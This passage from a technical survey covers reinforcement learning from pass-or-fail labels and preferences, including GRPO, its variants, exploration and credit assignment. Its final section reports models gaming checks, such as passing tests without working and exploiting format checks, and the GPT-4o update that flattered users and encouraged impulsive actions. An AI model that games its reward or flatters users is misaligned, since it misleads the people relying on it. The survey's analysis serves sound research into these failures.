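| 9 and 10 | 99.988% and 99.995% | 111,000 | 15 |

Each comparison uses two episodes, so 15 comparisons require 30 episodes. Labels require about 66 episodes in the top row and 1,520 in the middle row. The number of comparisons stays at 15 because a preference depends only on the gap between the two episodes' scores, which is always one point. Labels saturate, so at scores of 4 and 5 the two episodes get different labels in only about one pair in 41.

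In this sense, Chatterji and colleagues are right that labels are weaker. Chen and colleagues call preferences the weaker feedback, but they compare preferences with an outcome whose mean is the total reward R, which lies between 0 and 1. In their preference model, the inspector prefers τ₁ with probability μ(β(R₁ − R₂)), where β measures how sharply the inspector tells attempts apart.

Suppose the outcome is a yes or no, and two attempts succeed 50% and 60% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 200 labels for each attempt. With β = 1, the inspector prefers the better attempt only 52.5% of the time, so telling them apart takes about 1,600 comparisons. With β = 10, it takes 15. Preferences are still weaker in that they never show how often either attempt succeeds, but whether they are also less efficient depends on how good the inspector is at comparing.

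### Choosing what to compare with

Preferences also saturate when the gap between the two attempts is large. If the robot compares every attempt with the same clumsy fold, whose score is 0, attempts with scores of 9 and 10 both win almost every time. Finding out which is better takes 111,000 comparisons for each attempt, as many as with labels, whereas comparing the two directly takes 15.

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use a fixed comparison of this kind to turn the inspector's preferences into rewards for an ordinary learning algorithm.

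1. It plays a random policy once and keeps the trajectory, τ₀.
2. It maintains a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far.
3. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory τ, the method checks how far the functions in the set disagree about the difference between τ and τ₀.
4. If they nearly agree, it returns that difference without asking anyone. Otherwise it asks the inspector to compare τ with τ₀ many times, converts the preference rate into a difference in reward, and removes the functions that no longer fit.

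The learning algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with real rewards, as long as it tolerates small errors in the rewards. For feedback on whole trajectories, it must also be able to learn from one reward per episode. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how many episodes the algorithm plays, so people do much less work than if they were asked about every episode.

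The bound on the number of questions also contains 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the preference curve over the possible reward gaps. If a ten-step episode can earn up to 10 points, 1/α² is about 500 million. A trajectory from a random policy needs no preparation, but the better the agent becomes, the less it can learn from beating that trajectory. Wang and colleagues also adapt an optimistic algorithm to preferences, which reduces the dependence on the complexity of the reward function from cubic to linear, but the algorithm still compares everything with one early trajectory.

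*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SE-POPO, an algorithm designed for language models. The agent writes a response, and a second policy writes another to compare it with. SE-POPO keeps the second policy fixed for a while, trains the agent to beat it, and then uses the trained agent as the new second policy.

Suppose the second policy scores 0 and the best possible score is 10. An agent that scores 1 wins 73% of comparisons, while the best policy would win nearly all of them, a gap of 27 percentage points. Once the agent scores 9, gaining the last point raises its win rate by less than 0.01 percentage points, so it has almost nothing left to learn from comparisons with the second policy. If the second policy also scores 9, gaining that point raises the agent's win rate by 23 percentage points.

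The proof of this method relies on a bound on the agent's shortfall in score. As long as the agent's response scores at most 1 point more than the comparison, this shortfall is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in preference rate, where R_max is the range of possible scores. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows only as a power of R_max. Earlier bounds grew exponentially, and Xie and co-authors conjectured in 2024 that this might be unavoidable.

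With preferences, the agent can raise the standard by comparing its trajectory with a better one, but it can't do this with labels because it can't change the inspector's pass mark.

Pacchiano and colleagues let the agent choose both sides of each comparison. After every answer, it fits w by logistic regression on the feature differences and discards every policy that is clearly worse than another. It then plays the two remaining policies whose expected features differ most in directions where it has little data. Playing the most promising policy against itself would keep the losses low but reveal little about which other policies are better. As the set shrinks, the agent plays better policies, and the two it compares tend to be similar in quality.

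Regret here is the score lost, averaged over the two policies. If the agent knows the transitions, regret grows roughly as κd√N, where N is the number of pairs of episodes and κ is again the flatness constant. Learning the transitions adds terms of order √N that depend on S, A and H. The agent has to search over pairs of history-dependent policies, which is even harder than searching for a single optimistic policy because there are more candidates.

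### Optimism without a level

Optimistic exploration is a problem when the overall level of reward is unknown, because the agent can assign a high reward to every trajectory without contradicting any label. Chen and colleagues face this problem when they extend their algorithm for outcome rewards to preferences, because the algorithm favours pairs of reward and value functions with a high initial value.

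Suppose the agent adds 0.3 to every reward and every value at step 1. The two functions remain consistent with each other, and the predicted preferences don't change because both trajectories gain 0.3. But the value at the start is 0.3 higher, so the algorithm selects the inflated pair. It would choose the largest increase the candidate functions allow, regardless of which policies are worth trying.

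The correction is to subtract the value of a reference policy. The algorithm now maximises

λ · [f(start) − V_ref(R)] − (disagreement between f and R) − (logistic loss of R on the preferences)

where V_ref(R) is the average total reward that R assigns to the reference policy's recorded trajectories. Adding 0.3 to everything raises both terms in the square brackets by 0.3, so the inflation no longer pays. The agent is optimistic only about how much better than the reference policy it could be.

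In each round, the agent plays the same H episodes as with outcome rewards, and pairs each with one that follows the reference policy throughout. The total number of episodes it needs is of the same order, up to constants that depend on β. A large β makes inspectors more decisive but flattens the curve at large gaps, so these constants can matter when the reference policy is poor.

Ren and Xie prove a similar result for recorded data. Each record is a pair of trajectories from the same policy, labelled with the one the inspector preferred. Their algorithm for outcome labels only needs a logistic fit in place of the squared-error fit. It needs no reference correction, perhaps because it is pessimistic and evaluates each policy relative to the recorded behaviour, so a constant added to every trajectory cancels out. The shortfall is of order H²√(C/n), as with outcome labels, except that n is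 now the number of pairs.

This bound also contains constants for the shape of the preference curve over gaps of up to H points, and these can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. All of these guarantees concern the expected total reward and don't cover the success objective, for which the agent would also need to know the level.

### Ranking attempts and ranking policies

Preferences between trajectories do not always determine which policy is better, even under the score objective. Wang and colleagues prove that if the inspector always prefers the trajectory with the higher score, however small the gap, the best policy can be impossible to identify.

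Suppose a neat fold is better than a plain one, which is better than a torn shirt. One policy always produces plain folds, and another produces a neat fold or a torn shirt with equal chance. Which policy is better depends on whether the plain fold is nearly as good as the neat one or nearly as bad as the tear. An inspector who never makes a mistake would rank the three results in the same order either way, so we couldn't tell from the rankings. We could tell from an inconsistent inspector's choices, because preferring one result to another 95% of the time implies a larger gap than preferring it 55% of the time.

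The agent also has to know the shape of the curve that links gaps to preference rates. A preference rate of 73% means a gap of 1 point on the logistic curve but a different gap on another curve. Wang and colleagues show that even with only two candidate curves, the best policy can be undetermined. For the success objective, yes-or-no labels avoid this problem if the agent compares policies by how often they pass.

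Winning comparisons is also a different goal from maximizing expected score. A standard fold might always score 0, while a fancy fold scores 1 in nine attempts out of ten and −20 in the tenth, when it rips the shirt. The fancy fold then has an expected score of −1.1 but wins about 66% of comparisons with the standard one. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this conflict by defining the "preference" for one policy over another as the logistic curve applied to the difference between their expected scores. This preference is not the rate at which the policy's trajectories win.

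People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. When preferences don't come from scores, winning comparisons may be the only goal left. Wang and colleagues therefore aim for a *von Neumann winner*, a policy, possibly randomised, that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. They search for one by having two copies of the agent play against each other. When preferences depend only on the final states, each copy can run a standard algorithm designed for changing rewards, treating a win as the reward at the end of the episode.

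### How consistently people rate and compare

Whether 15 comparisons can replace hundreds of labels depends on how reliably people compare. Suppose an inspector prefers the first of two attempts with probability μ(β(z₁ − z₂)), where z is the score behind the labels. If the two attempts have nearly equal scores and a chance of success p, comparisons need fewer episodes than labels when β is larger than √(2p(1 − p)). This threshold is 0.71 when half of all attempts pass and 0.14 when 99% pass. People can therefore be quite bad at comparing good attempts, with a low β, and still rank them in fewer episodes than labels would need.

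Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, recommend using both ratings and comparisons. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are enough to show roughly how good an item is, but they don't distinguish well between items of similar quality, and a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. Comparisons distinguish such items well but waste effort early on, for example on deciding which of two hopeless candidates is worse. The proposed algorithm can therefore start with ratings and switch to comparisons once it has found the serious contenders.

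While developing their algorithm, Goldberger and Rudi fell into what they call a trap. Ratings reduce uncertainty about the average quality of all items, so an algorithm that rewards any reduction in uncertainty collects too many ratings. The average doesn't help to pick the best few items, so the final version does not reward learning it. For a robot that maximises its chance of passing, however, the average matters, and comparisons don't provide it.

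The most direct evidence about people comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which the same experts judged the same Chinese paintings both singly and in pairs. The study used 150 paintings in three categories, with five experts for each category. The experts rated five aspects of every painting from 1 to 5 and compared pairs of paintings on the same aspects, with ties allowed.

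On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among the experts was 0.795 for the rankings from comparisons and 0.697 for the rankings from ratings. Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective aspects. Part of the gap might reflect effort, since each expert made 612 comparisons for every 50 ratings, but it remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments.

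Ratings were still needed to set the scale. Zhao and colleagues converted the comparisons into scores with two statistical methods and anchored the scores with paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Without these anchors, the average gap between the two methods' scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 points on the five-point scale. Because the ratings had five levels, the study does not show how well yes-or-no labels would have worked. Such labels carry less detail, but they would probably suffer from the same differences in how strictly people judge.

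Agreement also depends on which pairs people see. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight annotators judged which of two captions better fitted an image, and the majority matched the reference answer every time. But many of the pairs differed widely in quality, so the task was often easy. An agent that follows SE-POPO's approach ends up with pairs of nearly equal quality, and people will agree much less about those.

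Having several people rate each item can offset some of the inconsistency. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured how reliable people's preference ratings of text and audio are. Moderate consistency took three or four raters. About nine raters were enough for good consistency on audio, but nine fell just short of it on text. Binary ratings were especially prone to recency effects, in which the order of the items influences the answer. For a robot, using nine raters would take nine times the human work per episode, but the robot wouldn't have to run any extra episodes.

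It is less certain that ratings and comparisons reflect the same underlying scores. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Bansal and co-authors in which the two disagreed on a substantial fraction of items, even when the same annotators gave both. If people attend to different things when they see two shirts side by side than when they rate one alone, preferences inferred from differing labels will not match the preferences those people would have stated. Adding a few labels to set the level of the scores would then also be less reliable.

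People may make fewer mistakes when they compare two items directly than when they score each separately. According to an older argument, comparisons can never do better than numerical scores, because anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that this argument assumes both kinds of answer are equally noisy, and reports experiments with people in which that assumption was false.

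*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) finds that comparisons give better estimates than scores when the noise per comparison is low enough relative to the noise per score. This threshold does not depend on the number of answers collected. A designer can therefore collect a small sample of each, estimate the noise, and choose between them before collecting the rest.

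## Training on pass-or-fail labels in practice

People who train robots and language models on yes-or-no labels mostly use *policy gradient* methods, which don't model the labels or the transitions. The agent plays a batch of episodes, makes the actions in the successful ones slightly more likely, and repeats.

### The policy gradient from one bit

Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. This probability depends on adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities and the transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The transition terms in that sum don't depend on the parameters and drop out of the gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises a quantity fastest. The gradient of the chance of success V is therefore

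∇V = E[ y · (∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ log π(a_H | s_H)) ]

where E is the average over episodes. The agent estimates this average from a batch of episodes and takes a small step in that direction. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992. The formula needs no feature map and no logistic curve, and it holds for any labelling rule.

The label y multiplies the terms for all H steps equally. If the robot successfully folds a shirt in ten actions, one of which is a clumsy grip, the update makes that grip more likely along with the nine good actions. The grip becomes less likely only over many episodes, because it is less common in the successful ones.

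Subtracting a *baseline* b from the label can reduce the noise in the estimate. The average update stays the same, because the probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1 and so ∇ log π averages to zero. A natural choice for b is the recent success rate p. Suppose that at one step the robot flips a coin between two grips that work equally well, so the ideal update would leave their probabilities unchanged. Without a baseline, each success pushes the policy towards whichever grip the robot used, and the variance of the update is proportional to p. With the baseline, it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is ten times smaller at a 90% success rate.

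At a 1% success rate, the baseline makes almost no difference. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes training in this situation as usually having no signal, with an occasional outsized jump. The baseline can even increase the variance of the updates. If a single choice decides the label, and a one-parameter policy gets it right 90% of the time, subtracting a baseline of 0.9 makes the variance 64 times larger, because the rare failures now cause big updates. In long episodes, most steps have little effect on the label, so the coin flip is more typical than this example.

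### A test on a grid

In a small experiment by Chatterji and colleagues, an agent trained with REINFORCE learned a good policy from pass-or-fail labels alone. The agent moved up, down, left or right on a 10 × 15 grid for 30 steps, with a random start and goal in each episode. The label was 1 only if the agent was at the goal or next to it during the last three steps. The policy was a neural network with ten hidden layers of width four, which received the positions of the agent and the goal. Each update used 30 trajectories, and the learning curve averages 40 runs.

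The label depends on several steps jointly, so it isn't a sum of per-step rewards. Still, the task is easy. The agent needs no memory, because it can walk to the goal, which is at most 23 moves from any start, and then step back and forth beside it. An agent that moves at random also succeeds roughly once in 120 episodes, so more than a fifth of batches of 30 contain a success. The experiment shows that learning from one bit per episode is possible, but it tests neither of the paper's optimistic algorithms, and the labels don't follow the logistic model those algorithms are based on.

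### One answer as one episode

Developers of language models use the same gradient on tasks with checkable answers. The state is the question plus the text generated so far, each action adds a token, and the label arrives when the answer is complete. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists three kinds of check: comparing the final answer with a known one, running the model's code against tests, and verifying that the answer meets a constraint, such as a required format.

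Some of the theory's difficulties disappear when a language model only generates text. The transitions are known and deterministic, because adding a token to a text has only one result. The state contains the whole history, so a Markov policy is enough. The label is usually deterministic too. None of this holds for a model that browses the web or uses other tools, because the result of a tool call isn't known in advance and the model observes only part of its environment.

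The assumption of fixed, known features fails in both cases. A language model has no feature list φ(τ) specified in advance, and training changes the model's internal features. The confidence bound for logistic labels therefore doesn't apply, and the usual training methods have no uncertainty bonus that could use it.

The episodes are also long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that an answer to an easy maths problem takes about 500 tokens, while one to a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

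Shao and co-authors introduced *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, in 2024, and DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. GRPO takes its baseline from other answers to the same question.

1. The model writes G answers to one question.
2. A checker gives each answer a label of 0 or 1.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average label from each label and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
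4. It multiplies the gradient terms of every token in an answer by that answer's advantage.

GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, and it usually penalises drift away from a reference model. If a fraction p of the group succeeds, each correct answer gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)), so rare outcomes have the largest effect. With one success among 16 answers, the success gets 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. With 15 successes, the single failure gets −3.87.

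### Groups that teach nothing

If all the labels in a group are the same, every label equals the average and every advantage is zero. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

At a 1% success rate, 16 attempts at a question all fail 85% of the time. Attempts also all get the same label when a question becomes too easy. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a variant of GRPO, reports that the number of questions with only correct answers keeps rising during training, so each batch contains fewer useful questions.

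Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured the problem while training a model with 9 billion parameters on grade-school maths. With four attempts per question, 69% of 800 logged groups had identical labels, with 55% all wrong and 14% all right. With two attempts, 90% of groups had identical labels. That share would have been 56% if every question had been equally hard, but most were either far too hard or already easy for the model.

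Another experiment compared the group average with a fixed rule that gives +1 to every correct answer and −1 to every wrong one. All runs took 200 training steps and started from a model that solved 25.5% of the test problems.

| Attempts per question | Group average as baseline | Fixed +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

The gap at four attempts is hard to explain by lost gradient alone. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average GRPO update is exactly (1 − 1/G) times the true gradient, because groups with both passes and failures make up for groups whose labels are all the same. Nie and colleagues calculate that with the division, the average update at a 25% success rate is still about 70% as large as under the fixed rule. They conclude that the number of groups producing some signal matters, not the average size of the signal. Their result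 at eight attempts suggests that the problem mostly affects very small groups.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the fixed rule still makes all of them less likely. Nie and colleagues prove that on average this raises the chance that at least one of G attempts succeeds. But if the model almost never succeeds, making one wrong answer less likely mostly makes other wrong answers more likely. Training also mainly helped the model find solutions it could already reach. In a separate analysis, single-attempt success rose by 11.9 percentage points, while success within 100 attempts rose by only 2.2.

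Another remedy, used in the DAPO algorithm, is to discard questions whose answers are all right or all wrong and draw new questions until the batch is full. *DAPO* reports that training reached the same performance faster with this method. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75, and that it increased the computation needed for each step.

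*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding questions concentrates training on those of medium difficulty, and gives hard questions more attempts instead. This can take many attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one success and one failure takes 1/(p(1−p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the success rate. That is 3 attempts at a 50% success rate and about 100 at 1%.

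Two methods change the group. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary success to each group when it computes the average, so failures get a negative advantage even when every real answer is wrong. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the first part of a reference solution as a hint and adjusts the hint's length until the model succeeds at a chosen rate. Plain GRPO solved about 35% of that paper's hard questions within 16 attempts, and the hints made many of the others learnable. The hints require worked solutions, which a pass-or-fail checker doesn't provide.

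It is less clear how much the silent groups hurt the final model. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of questions with no correct answer and the model's performance. But a weaker model fails more questions, so the correlation would be negative even if silent groups did no harm.

### Which questions count most

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the training objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that REINFORCE maximises the probability p of a correct answer, averaged over all questions, while GRPO with large groups maximises roughly the average of arcsin √p. Training only on correct answers, with equal total weight for each question, comes close to maximising the average of ln p.

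In each case, the update for a question is a weight times the gradient of p, the model's probability of answering it correctly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the weights for large groups and proposes MaxRL, which divides by the group's success rate instead of its standard deviation. With small groups, GRPO's weight is the average standard deviation of a group's labels divided by p(1−p).

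| Method | Weight at p = 1% | Weight at p = 50% | Weight at p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 10.1 | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| MaxRL, 16 attempts | 14.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Exact ln p | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives equal weight to questions the model almost always answers correctly and questions it almost always gets wrong. MaxRL gives more weight to the hard questions, and using more attempts per question brings its objective closer to the exact logarithm of the probability of a correct answer.

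Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. A sufficiently flexible model that answers everything correctly is optimal under all of them, so the choice affects only the path of training. That path mattered a lot in the experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. When small models trained on a million different mazes, GRPO with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 16. The paper also trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths questions. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, models trained with MaxRL were also more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts than both the GRPO-trained and untrained models.

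### What the model must already be able to do

None of these weights help with a question that the model never answers correctly. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, make this precise for a simplified language model with fixed features and one correct answer per question. If the model starts with a chance α of giving the correct answer, the number of labels needed to bring the error down to ε is of order

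(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

where γ measures how clearly the features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. Up to logarithms, no method can do better in the worst case.

If the model can only guess, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer. For ten steps with four options each, 1/α is about a million. If a checker could also confirm after each step that the answer was correct so far, that million would fall to about 40 (four options times ten steps). Jia and colleagues found that outcome labels can replace per-step rewards, which is consistent with this because their recordings already contain the right actions.

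Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu see the same barrier in a real model. On the hardest of 500 maths questions, an 8-billion-parameter model failed completely before and after post-training.

### Exploration and variety

Unlike an optimistic agent, a language model under GRPO explores only through the randomness of its sampling, and training tends to reduce that randomness.

One reason is that the label gives no credit for variety. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a model that always writes the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that spreads its probability over all correct answers. In theory, the penalty for drifting away from the reference model solves this. Mroueh works out the best policy under that penalty after each round of GRPO. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, its log-odds of success on a question are

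ln(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) + 1/(λ √(p(1 − p)))

where p_ref is the reference model's success rate, p is the success rate from the previous round, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a question that the reference model solves 10% of the time settles at about 45%. All correct answers to a question become more likely by the same factor, so their relative frequencies don't change.

This calculation treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared models during GRPO training with untrained copies that made the same number of attempts. The trained models solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer. They also produced fewer distinct answers to questions they had never solved. Those questions had produced no direct updates, so the loss of variety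 must have spread from the solved ones.

Song and colleagues added an exploration bonus of 1/√n for a final answer that the model has already given n times. Final answers are practical to count, unlike whole texts, because the models gave fewer than 50 distinct ones per question on average. The bonus consistently helped the models solve more training questions, but it didn't consistently improve test results. A possible reason is that a maths checker always marks the same answer the same way, so one attempt is enough to show that an answer is wrong, yet the model still earns a bonus for repeating it.

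Subtracting 0.5 from the bonus worked better. An answer then gets a positive bonus until the model has given it four times, and a penalty afterwards. Penalising repeated answers within the same batch also helped. Both versions beat plain GRPO on nearly all measures in tests with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Finer credit

When a long task with tools fails, GRPO applies the same penalty to a wrong call at the third turn and to dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang's survey covers 56 methods that try to assign credit more finely.

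If a step's credit is the change in the chance of success, the most direct way to measure that chance is to stop partway through an answer, let the model finish it several times, and count the successes. This method suits language models because they can continue from any given text. But with 16 continuations, the standard error can be as high as 12.5 percentage points, so the method could miss a step that changes the chance of success by 5 points. Even with this much error, checking ten points in one answer takes 160 continuations.

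Agents that use tools are harder to restart. The text of a conversation doesn't record everything about a website or a file system, so two runs from the same text may start in different situations. Zhang recommends restoring the environment as well, and repeating identical runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

Many methods avoid the extra runs by using another model to judge each step. Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in full, 32 address the lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps. The model's judgment is only a prediction of how much a step contributed, and someone still has to test it against actual continuations.

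### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

When no checker exists, a developer can use people's verdicts on single responses. KTO, which Ethayarajh and co-authors introduced in 2024, learns from stored responses, each labelled with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It doesn't need two responses to the same prompt, unlike direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training on pairwise preferences.

KTO works with the quantity

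r = ln(π(response) / π_ref(response))

which measures how much more likely the response has become than under the reference model. *Humanline* (2025) gives the full loss. Apart from separate weights for the two kinds of label, KTO maximises μ(β(r − z₀)) for a thumbs-up and μ(β(z₀ − r)) for a thumbs-down. Here β sets how sharply the value changes, and z₀ is the average of r over the model's own responses. A thumbs-up response therefore has to become more likely by more than this average. In practice, KTO estimates z₀ by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

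A later method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), treats the problem as ordinary logistic regression, with r as the score. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes the method and notes that the BCO loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, so single labels can replace pairs.

KTO and BCO differ most on responses that the model gets badly wrong. If a thumbs-up response is 4 points on the wrong side of the reference point, the slope of KTO's loss is only 0.02, while the slope of BCO's is 0.98 (with β = 1 and equal weights). BCO therefore corrects the model much more strongly, which is better if the label is right, but KTO is safer if someone clicked the wrong button.

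*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends KTO to models that refine a whole text in several passes instead of writing it token by token. All of these methods can learn from old data, but that data has no labels for the new responses that the updated model would write.

### When the label rewards the wrong thing

An output can earn a label of 1 by passing the check without doing what the designer wanted. A maths answer can be correct even though the reasoning is wrong, and code can pass its tests but still not work as intended. Mroueh notes that checkable rewards seem less prone to such failures than reward models learned from preferences, but cites work in which models exploited format checks when the penalty for drift was weak.

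Mroueh's formula also shows how a small fault can grow. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are helpful and get a thumbs-up, 5% merely flatter the user but also get a thumbs-up, and 85% get a thumbs-down. Training makes both kinds of approved response more likely by the same factor. If it eliminates the responses that get a thumbs-down, every label is 1, but helpful responses have risen only to 67% and flattery has risen to 33%. Without the drift penalty, a model that only flattered would get the same reward.

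Something similar may have contributed to the failure of an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, concluded that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

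The incident doesn't show how much harm the thumbs data did on its own, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes each change may have contributed, but it did not publish a comparison with a version that left out the new reward.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates among their measures, so they could easily miss the same problems as the new reward. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users seemed to like it.
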